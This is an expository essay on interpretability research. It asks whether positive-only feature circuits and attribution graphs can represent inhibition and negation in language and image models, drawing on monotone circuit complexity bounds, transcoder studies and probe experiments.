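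Two forms of activation patching can distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates. Noising starts from the original prompt and replaces a signal with its value from an altered prompt. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores a signal to its original value. With two input signals, an AND gate switches off if either is replaced, but does not switch on if only one is restored. An OR gate switches on if either is restored, but does not switch off if only one is replaced. Replacing or restoring one signal changes the output of an ADDER gate.

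The scheme has no NOT gate, and all three of its gates are monotone. Chen and colleagues nevertheless state that combinations of these gates can represent any circuit. Applying their test to functions with inhibition shows how it handles negation. The last two rows of this table are not among their examples.

| B | original A₁, A₂ | altered A₁, A₂ | signals that noising finds | signals that denoising finds | label |
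|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ AND A₂ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | both | neither | AND |
| A₁ OR A₂ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | neither | both | OR |
| A₁ + A₂ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | both | both | ADDER |
| A₁ AND NOT A₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | both | neither | AND |
| A₁ − A₂ | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | both | both | ADDER |

A veto is labeled AND, and a subtraction is labeled ADDER. The test checks whether a signal has its original value, not whether it is active. In the fourth row, A₂ is originally 0, so the input "A₂ has its original value" already contains the negation. Monotone circuits can compute XOR in the same way if they are given complemented inputs.

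This happens with the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, which stop other heads from attending to a repeated name. In the circuit of Chen and colleagues, they form an AND gate with another group of heads, because the heads that copy names need both groups to work correctly. The gate correctly shows that the S-inhibition heads are necessary, but it doesn't show that they work by inhibition.

Even their small OR-gate demonstration uses subtraction, which ReLU neurons need for an exact OR. It computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the two signals.

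Chen and colleagues tested the AND, OR and ADDER labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while OR gates combined heads with the same function, which could back each other up.

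How common each gate is depends on the search method. ACDC, which tests connections one by one, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. A faster method based on gradients found far fewer OR connections. A third method, which learns which connections to keep, found mostly ADDER connections and few of the other two. The labeling also relies on the assumption that the noising and denoising circuits should have the same number of connections. If one circuit is too large, some ADDER connections get the wrong label. These proportions are therefore weak evidence of how much GPT-2 uses each kind of logic.

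### Inhibition that changes where a model attends

Because the original attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to one word rather than another. They therefore have no edge for inhibition that works by redirecting attention, as the S-inhibition heads do, even if every feature involved is active.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one position to another is a sum of products, each involving one feature from each position. These products can be positive or negative, so listing the largest of each kind shows which pairs of features increase or reduce attention.

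They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Part of the score came from a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed this feature from the score calculation, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts instead.

Explaining the attention itself is harder because each word's share depends on the other words' scores. Suppose two words each have a score of 2, so each receives half of the attention. If a negative product lowers the first word's score by 3, the second word's share rises to 95%, although its own score has not changed. The reason for the increase is among the products that make up the first word's score. Kamath and colleagues calculate these negative products for all positions, but so far they have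 to find the important ones by hand.

Their graphs also don't solve the problem of inactive features. The part of an edge that passes through attention is proportional to the activity of both features it connects, so it is 0 if either is inactive.

### A feature that suppresses cats

Inhibition also appears in networks that generate images. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates pictures from text prompts. In the attribution graph for a cat feature, they found a feature that has many negative edges and responds most strongly to the word "dog". They suggest that this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

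Their graphs break down a feature's total input before the ReLU. If excitation contributes 2 and inhibition contributes −5, the total is −3 and the feature is inactive, but the graph still shows both contributions. A researcher can therefore trace what suppresses a cat feature on a dog prompt. This works only for the feature the researcher chooses as the graph's endpoint. Every other feature in the graph must be active, so suppressed features in the middle of a circuit are still missing.

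Mazur and colleagues tested the suppressor on 12 scenes, using three random starting points for each. They multiplied the activity of selected features by negative numbers, which reverses and strengthens the features' effects. Annotators judged the images without knowing which features had changed.

| prompt | features changed | result in 36 images |
|---|---|---|
| cat | cat features × −60 | cat disappeared in 32 |
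| dog | suppressor × −60 | no cat appeared |
| dog | dog features × −60 | dog disappeared in 29, cat appeared in 1 |
| dog | dog features × −20, suppressor × −30 | dog became a cat in 13 |

Changing a dog into a cat worked much better when Mazur and colleagues changed both the dog features and the suppressor. They acknowledge that this experiment also used different strengths from the others, so the comparison does not isolate the suppressor's role.

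A second reason for caution is that the cats in the last row may result from artificial excitation rather than from the removal of inhibition. Multiplying the suppressor by −30 turns its negative edges into strong positive ones. Setting it to 0 would only remove its inhibition of the cat features, so that would be a more direct test.

When the target is active, the graph shows both the excitation and the inhibition it receives, without any special treatment. On the prompt "a white stop sign", features for "white" inhibit a feature for red, while features for "stop sign" excite it. The excitation usually outweighs the inhibition, and the sign comes out red. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in a minority of images. On this and two similar prompts, also suppressing three of the features that excite red gave the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 images.

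### Circuits made of single weights

A different approach is to train a network whose circuits are easy to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand is nonzero. Every edge in a circuit is one of the model's own weights, with its original sign.

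One circuit decides whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It needs only 12 nodes and nine edges. An early layer writes to two channels, each of which carries one number:

| opening mark | channel "there is a quotation mark" | channel "type of mark" |
|---|---|---|
| double | positive | positive |
| single | positive | negative |
| none | near 0 | near 0 |

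An attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. A negative value in the second channel stands for a single quotation mark, not for the absence of something. Transcoder features cannot be negative, so a transcoder would need two features to represent what this channel represents with one number.

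In another circuit, activity can fall without any negative weight, so a search for negative weights would not have found the effect. A head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to decide how many brackets to close at the end of a list. Adding other text lowers the average because the brackets then make up a smaller share of the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would therefore cause the model to make errors, and they did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

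Circuit-finding methods that delete a neuron by fixing its activity at its average value can hide part of a negation. In a NOT gate such as ReLU(1 − x), the 1 might come from a neuron whose activity is constant. Fixing that neuron at its average changes nothing, so the finished circuit would omit it and show only the negative weight from x.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which describes the speech-verb neuron, goes further and examines what each weight does. Its method deletes one weight at a time and finds the text on which the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, and the weight passes if the rule also works on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one of the sparse models and 10% in another, compared with less than 2% in two ordinary models.

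The rules for the speech-verb neuron divide its inputs into five groups: weights for speech verbs, weights that inhibit the neuron on words like "thought", a weight that inhibits it on modal verbs, a group for punctuation and a group for particular words. The rules state only when a weight matters, so a rule such as "matters after *thought*" could describe excitation or inhibition. To tell which, one has to check the signs of the weight and of the signal it receives.

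Gao and colleagues acknowledge that sparse models are too inefficient to compete with the most capable models. They have begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer, but the results are preliminary.

### When "inhibitory" means excitatory

Studies that report signs may use them in opposite ways. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied two transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. He deleted one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and measured how all features in later layers changed. In the main experiment, he found 52,116 substantial effects and classified 80.1% as inhibitory.

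But he calls an effect inhibitory if deleting the source lowers the target's activity. This is usually called excitation, since the target was more active with the source present.

| when the source is deleted, the target | Kendiukhov's term | usual term |
|---|---|---|
| becomes less active | inhibitory | excitatory |
| becomes more active | excitatory | inhibitory |

Deleting a feature for DNA repair lowers the activity of a feature for the response to DNA damage. Kendiukhov lists this connection as inhibitory, although he also writes that the first feature "drives" the second. Across his four experiments, he calls 65.5% to 89.4% of the effects inhibitory. In the usual terms, most of the effects are excitatory, because deleting the first feature lowers the activity of the second.

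The signs also describe total effects, which may pass through several layers. If A inhibits B and B inhibits C, deleting A can lower C, so A counts as exciting C in the usual sense even though both connections have negative weights.

With the labels reversed, the experiment is a version of the search that Ameisen and colleagues proposed for suppressed features. In about 10,000 of the 52,116 effects, deleting a feature made a later one more active. Some of those later features may already have been active, but any that started at 0 were suppressed features that an attribution graph would have left out.

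## Whether the lower bounds apply to language model features

No theorem shows that positive feature circuits must fail for language models or grow exponentially. To get from the lower bounds to that conclusion, one has to assume all of the following:

1. The model computes some function of its features that no small monotone circuit can compute.
2. The explanation is a monotone circuit. It can list several combinations of features that each suffice for an output, but it never mentions an absence.
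3. No feature stands for the absence of another.
4. The number of active features varies from prompt to prompt.
5. A single explanation has to cover all prompts.
6. The explanation has to be right for every combination of features, even those that no text produces.

If the function is not monotone, the explanation must then be wrong for some combination of features. For a monotone function, the explanation can be right everywhere but may need exponentially many gates. The circuit theorems prove both results, but applying them to language models is an inference. Assumption 2 only defines positive feature circuits, but any of the other assumptions may be false.

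### What a single pass can compute

A single pass through a transformer with limited precision computes only functions in TC⁰. All of these have polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth proportional to log N. Nobody has proved that avoiding NOT ever takes exponentially more gates for functions with circuits this shallow. Matching and Tardos's function need exponentially many gates without NOT, but it is unknown whether a single pass could compute them for inputs of every size.

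Weaker bounds do apply. *Constant-Depth Circuits vs. Monotone Circuits* (Cavalar and Oliveira, 2023) shows that for every constant k, some monotone function needs about 2^((log n)^k) gates without negation. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute this function if they have NOT and parity gates. Threshold circuits can compute parity in constant depth, so these functions are in TC⁰.

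Cavalar and Oliveira also studied a family of problems in which the input is a list of constraints on some Boolean variables, with one bit for each possible constraint. The output is 1 if the constraints contradict one another. This is monotone, because adding a constraint never removes a contradiction. If the constraints are rules such as "if a and b, then c", a small monotone circuit can find contradictions by applying the rules repeatedly. If they are equations such as "an odd number of a, b and c are true", monotone circuits need exponential size. Cavalar and Oliveira proved that, for every finite set of constraint types, the smallest monotone circuits have either polynomial or exponential size. A positive explanation would therefore be a much better fit for a model that chains rules than for one that solves parity equations.

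The language model circuits described earlier use negation in simpler ways, such as the veto in the "can't answer" circuit. A veto isn't monotone, so an explanation with only positive edges is wrong, but adding one negative edge corrects the explanation. For these circuits, incorrect explanations are a more immediate problem than exponentially large ones.

### Typical inputs

A worst-case bound requires a circuit to be right on every input. Circuits that only have to be right on most inputs can be much smaller. In *The monotone complexity of k clique on random graphs*, Rossman considered graphs in which each edge is present independently, with a probability at which a clique of size k may or may not exist. For fixed k, monotone circuits with

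n^(k/4 + O(1))

gates are right on almost all such graphs. Being right on every graph takes about n^k gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 40, the exponent falls from 40 to 10 plus a constant.

Rossman proved a nearly matching lower bound for monotone circuits that work at two slightly different edge probabilities, and conjectured that it also holds for circuits that work at only one. He had already shown that constant-depth circuits with NOT gates also need about n^(k/4) gates. So on random graphs, NOT gates reduce the size of these constant-depth circuits by at most a factor of a fixed power of n, whatever k is.

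Much less is known about other monotone functions on independent random inputs. In 2014 Rossman noted that nobody had found a monotone function in NP on which every polynomial-size monotone circuit must err on even a 1/n^c share of such inputs. His own bound for cycles covers only shallow circuits. Every monotone function also agrees with some very simple monotone function slightly more often than chance. *A note on correlation inequalities for regular increasing families* (Chen and Dai, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for threshold gates when the function is 1 on half of all inputs.

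Small changes to the inputs can make a problem easy or hard. Suppose a monotone circuit has to accept an n-vertex graph that consists of one large clique and reject a random graph with half of the possible edges. Błasiok and Meierhöfer proved that polynomial size is enough if the clique has at least n/2^(C√(log n)) vertices, for a constant C, but not if the clique is much smaller.

The exponential bounds rely on inputs chosen to make monotone circuits fail. Cavalar and colleagues reduce the method to two conditions:

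- Among inputs with correct output 1, any given set of w variables is rarely all 1. The probability is at most q^(−w) for some large q.
- Among inputs with correct output 0, every long list of ANDs contains a robust sunflower. This holds, for example, if the variables are independent and each is 1 half of the time.

In November 2026 Cavalar and colleagues relaxed the second condition. The variables no longer have to be independent overall, as long as every small group of them behaves almost like a mixture of independent ones.

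Language model features probably satisfy neither condition. Features for "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so even pairs are far from independent. And no prompt activates close to half of the features in a dictionary of millions. If about a hundred features are active at a time, a hard problem whose test inputs are half ones could use only about 200 features. For 200 inputs, even the bound of 2^(N^(1/3)) for full rank modulo 2 is only 58 gates, ignoring constants.

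However, an explanation that holds only for typical inputs cannot rule out a dangerous output, because an attacker can search for prompts with the combinations of features on which it fails.

### Features for absence

If the dictionary contains a feature "not X" for every feature X, a positive explanation can express any function of the features, just as a monotone circuit can compute any Boolean function when its inputs include the negation of each variable.

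*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) describes two transcoder features that count as evidence against toxicity and for truthfulness, and that seem to respond to neutral, factual language. The presence of such language is an imperfect sign that toxicity is absent, since a friendly joke is neither toxic nor factual. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and finds that they are not exact opposites. So a model may represent falsehood partly by something other than a low value along the "is true" direction.

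If a model had a complement for every feature, most of the complements would be active at any time. With 100 of a million features active, 999,900 complements would be active too. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are usually trained with a penalty on activity. A feature with strength 1 on 0.1% of tokens adds 0.001 to the average penalty, while its complement adds 0.999. Training therefore strongly favors leaving the complement out, especially as a later unit can compute it from the original feature.

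Complements would also crowd the model's own activation space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that one layer can store exponentially many features that later layers can read linearly, as long as few are active at once. The complement of a rarely active feature is almost always active, so storing many complements would break that condition.

A dictionary can more easily include features for conditional absences, which are active only when some condition holds. The "can't answer" feature, for example, is never active outside chats. But the model computes this feature by inhibition, so a positive explanation that starts from it only skips the step that uses negation.

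### A fixed number of active features

TopK dictionaries keep the k most active features at each token position and set all others to 0. If exactly k features remain active at every position, all the activity patterns lie in the same slice. As shown earlier, a circuit can then replace NOT x with "at least k of the other features are active", and removing all NOT gates increases its size only polynomially.

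Take a dictionary of a million features with k = 100, and suppose that the "can't answer" feature fires in chats unless "known person" is active. The positive version of this rule is:

"chat" AND (at least 100 of the 999,999 features other than "known person" are active).

The rule is correct but explains almost nothing. A rule for the absence of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature would count the same features, except that it would include "known person" and leave out "Golden Gate Bridge". The other 999,998 features in the count have nothing to do with either concept. A reader can understand the first rule only by translating it back into "known person is absent".

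A polynomial increase can also be large. The general conversion adds on the order of n log² n gates, or about 400 million for a million features, ignoring the constant factor. If only a few features need complements, one threshold gate can compute each complement, but each gate has almost a million inputs.

The selection step also hides inhibition. When one feature becomes strong enough to enter the top 100, another drops out, even if no negative weight connects them. This competition keeps the number of active features fixed. TopK dictionaries therefore still use negation, but they apply it during selection, before the explanation starts.

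If the number of active features varies but never exceeds k, the substitutes no longer work. With k = 100, a prompt that activates 50 features would make every substitute 0, even for features that are absent. Fischer's inverter can provide the complements of all million features with seven NOT gates, because it only has to negate the counts from 1 to 100. Each of these gates again responds to the total number of active features, not to any particular concept.

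### One prompt or all prompts

An attribution graph explains one prompt at a time, so it only has to account for the output on that prompt, not on every possible input. A certificate for an output is a set of input values that guarantees that output, whatever the other inputs are.

| function | x | y | output | smallest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | x = 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | x = 1 and y = 0 |
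| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | y = 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | x = 1 and y = 1 |

If a monotone function outputs 1, the active inputs form a certificate, because switching on more inputs can't lower the output. An explanation of that output therefore never needs to mention that an input is off. For XOR with x = 1 and y = 0, the certificate must include the absence of y, because switching on y would change the output to 0.

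Explaining why a monotone function outputs 0 also requires citing absent inputs. For example, to explain why a model did not refuse a request, one has to say which conditions for refusing were missing, even if the refusal circuit has no negative weights.

The exponential lower bounds do not limit explanations of single prompts. When a monotone function outputs 1 on a particular input, a single AND of the active inputs is enough to explain that output, even for clique. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* points out that circuits built from sparse autoencoders and transcoders show which features influence others on a specific input, but not the overall dependence across all inputs or the function behind it.

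The difficulty returns when we combine the explanations of many prompts. The result is an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each combination of features, and it can be very long even for simple functions. For "at least 10 of these 20 features are active", it has 184,756 ANDs, although one threshold gate with positive weights computes the same function.

Allowing negation would not shorten a list of this kind if the function is monotone. Cavalar and Oliveira credit this result to Quine, who published it in 1953. The reason is that we can delete every negated input from the list. For example, one way to write the carry of a binary adder is

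(x AND y) OR (x AND z AND NOT y) OR (y AND z AND NOT x).

The second AND means that x and z suffice when y is absent. Since the carry is monotone, they also suffice when y is present, so NOT y is unnecessary. Deleting NOT x as well leaves (x AND y) OR (x AND z) OR (y AND z). Negation can shorten an explanation of a monotone function only if the explanation has more than two levels.

A function can also look monotone on the data when it isn't. Suppose x is active on legal contracts and y on knitting patterns, and no text in the data contains both. In the XOR network, the hidden unit that detects both then never fires, so its inhibitory connection has no effect. The network gives the same outputs as OR on these data, so the explanation "x or y caused the output" is always correct there. Deleting or patching units on the same data can't reveal the inhibition. But if both features are active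 on a contract for the sale of a knitting pattern, the explanation predicts 1 and the network outputs 0.

With many features, data almost never rule out a positive explanation. Ruling one out takes two prompts where the second activates all the features of the first and more, yet has output 0 instead of 1. If exactly 100 features in the dictionary are active on every prompt, no pattern can contain a different one, so any behaviour has a positive explanation that lists every pattern with output 1. That list is a lookup table, so we learn little about how the model works from knowing that a positive explanation exists. A useful explanation mentions only a few features, and one prompt can easily activate all of them along with another feature that changes the output to 0.

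### Do language models represent XORs?

If a model already has a feature for x XOR y, a positive explanation can use it without mentioning the absence of x or y. According to Newgas, Sam Marks reported in 2024 that linear probes (weighted sums trained to detect a property) could often recover the XOR of two features from a language model's activations.

In one experiment, statements about cities began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half of them contained "not". A probe on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), although this combination seems useless to the model. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, a probe could do no better than 75%, which any probe for OR achieves because OR and XOR agree in three of the four cases.

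The result caused concern that probes might fail on new kinds of data. Suppose a probe learns to detect x from data where y is always 0. On these data x and x XOR y are identical, so the probe might weight both equally and compute x + (x XOR y). When y is 1, this sum is 1 whether or not x is present, so the probe can't detect x. In practice, probes often still work on new kinds of data, though less well. This can happen if they give x more weight than the XOR. For example, 2x + (x XOR y) is 0 or 3 in training, so the threshold might be set at 1.5. When y is 1, the sum is 1 without x and 2 with x, so the same threshold still gives the right answers.

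Newgas's network for pairwise ANDs offers a reason for this difference. One can read both x and the XOR from its four groups of neurons, but each requires different weights.

| to read | A: both positive | B: only x positive | C: only y positive | D: both negative | sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 46 |
| x XOR y | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 267 |

Training a probe usually includes a penalty on large weights, so training tends to favour x. Newgas notes that penalising absolute values instead of squares can reverse this preference in some cases. He also leaves interference from other inputs out of his calculation.

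Geometry makes the original finding less surprising. XOR equals x + y − 2(x AND y), so a probe can read it from any layer that represents x, y and their AND. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) similarly notes that one extra dimension is enough for a plane to separate the cases of XOR. It also cites Thomas Cover's theorem that a single threshold gate can fit almost any labelling of a set of points if there are enough dimensions. The theorem alone can't explain the result for LLaMA, because the probes were also accurate on statements outside their training data.

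Some XORs are useful to a model. "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true because "Oslo is in Venezuela" is false. The truth of a statement is therefore the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether it would be true without that word. Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that representations of truth work for both affirmative and negated statements but take up more than one dimension, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026).

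These representations are less universal than they first seemed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the representations depend strongly on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. Probes that had learned the XOR of truth and a property that was constant across their training prompts would fail in this way, but there are many other possible causes.

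For positive feature circuits, the main limitation of this evidence is that the probe adds its own negative weights, such as the −2 in x + y − 2(x AND y). Reading an XOR with a probe therefore shows neither that the model has an XOR feature nor that later layers use one. Testing whether the model uses an XOR feature requires changing the activations along the XOR direction while keeping x and y fixed, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The error-correction test of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim might also help. If the model corrects small disturbances along the directions of x and y but not along the direction of their XOR, the XOR is probably a by-product.

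### Measuring what a positive-only search loses

The most direct test would use networks whose circuits are known. Newgas proposes his AND network as a test case for circuit-finding tools. The networks in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* would also work, because some learned formulas with negated variables and others learned formulas without them. Researchers could train transcoders on both kinds of network, search for circuits once with all edges and once with only positive ones, and compare the results with the true formulas.

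An average score can hide a missing negation if the test inputs rarely include the negated term. Take the clause "x₈ and x₁₇ and x₂₀, but not x₂₈" from one of these formulas. A positive-only search would at best find the first three inputs. If x₂₈ is present in 1% of the cases where these three are, the explanation is right in the other 99%. A better test compares pairs of inputs that differ only in x₂₈. One could also vary how often x₂₈ appears with the other three during training, from never to half of the time, to see how often it must appear before a method finds the negation.

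Circuit size is harder to measure. Finding a large positive circuit does not prove that no small one exists, because the search may have missed it. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) shows that even estimating the size of the smallest monotone circuit is hard in general, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, under which certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve. Experiments on size therefore need functions small enough for an exhaustive search, or functions with a proven lower bound.

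In a real language model, one could add up only the positive inputs and bias of each inactive transcoder feature, then count how many features would become active. This would find suppressed features without a second prompt or tests of different combinations of inhibitors. Many of them might be spurious activations that inhibition normally cancels, so one would then switch the features on and measure how much the model's predictions change.

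A final comparison would set all negative connections between transcoder features to 0, first without further training and then after retraining the rest of the transcoder. In the Backpack models, deleting negative weights did great damage, but training without them did little harm. If transcoders behaved similarly, features with only positive connections could imitate the model well, but the retrained circuit might compute the same outputs differently from the model.
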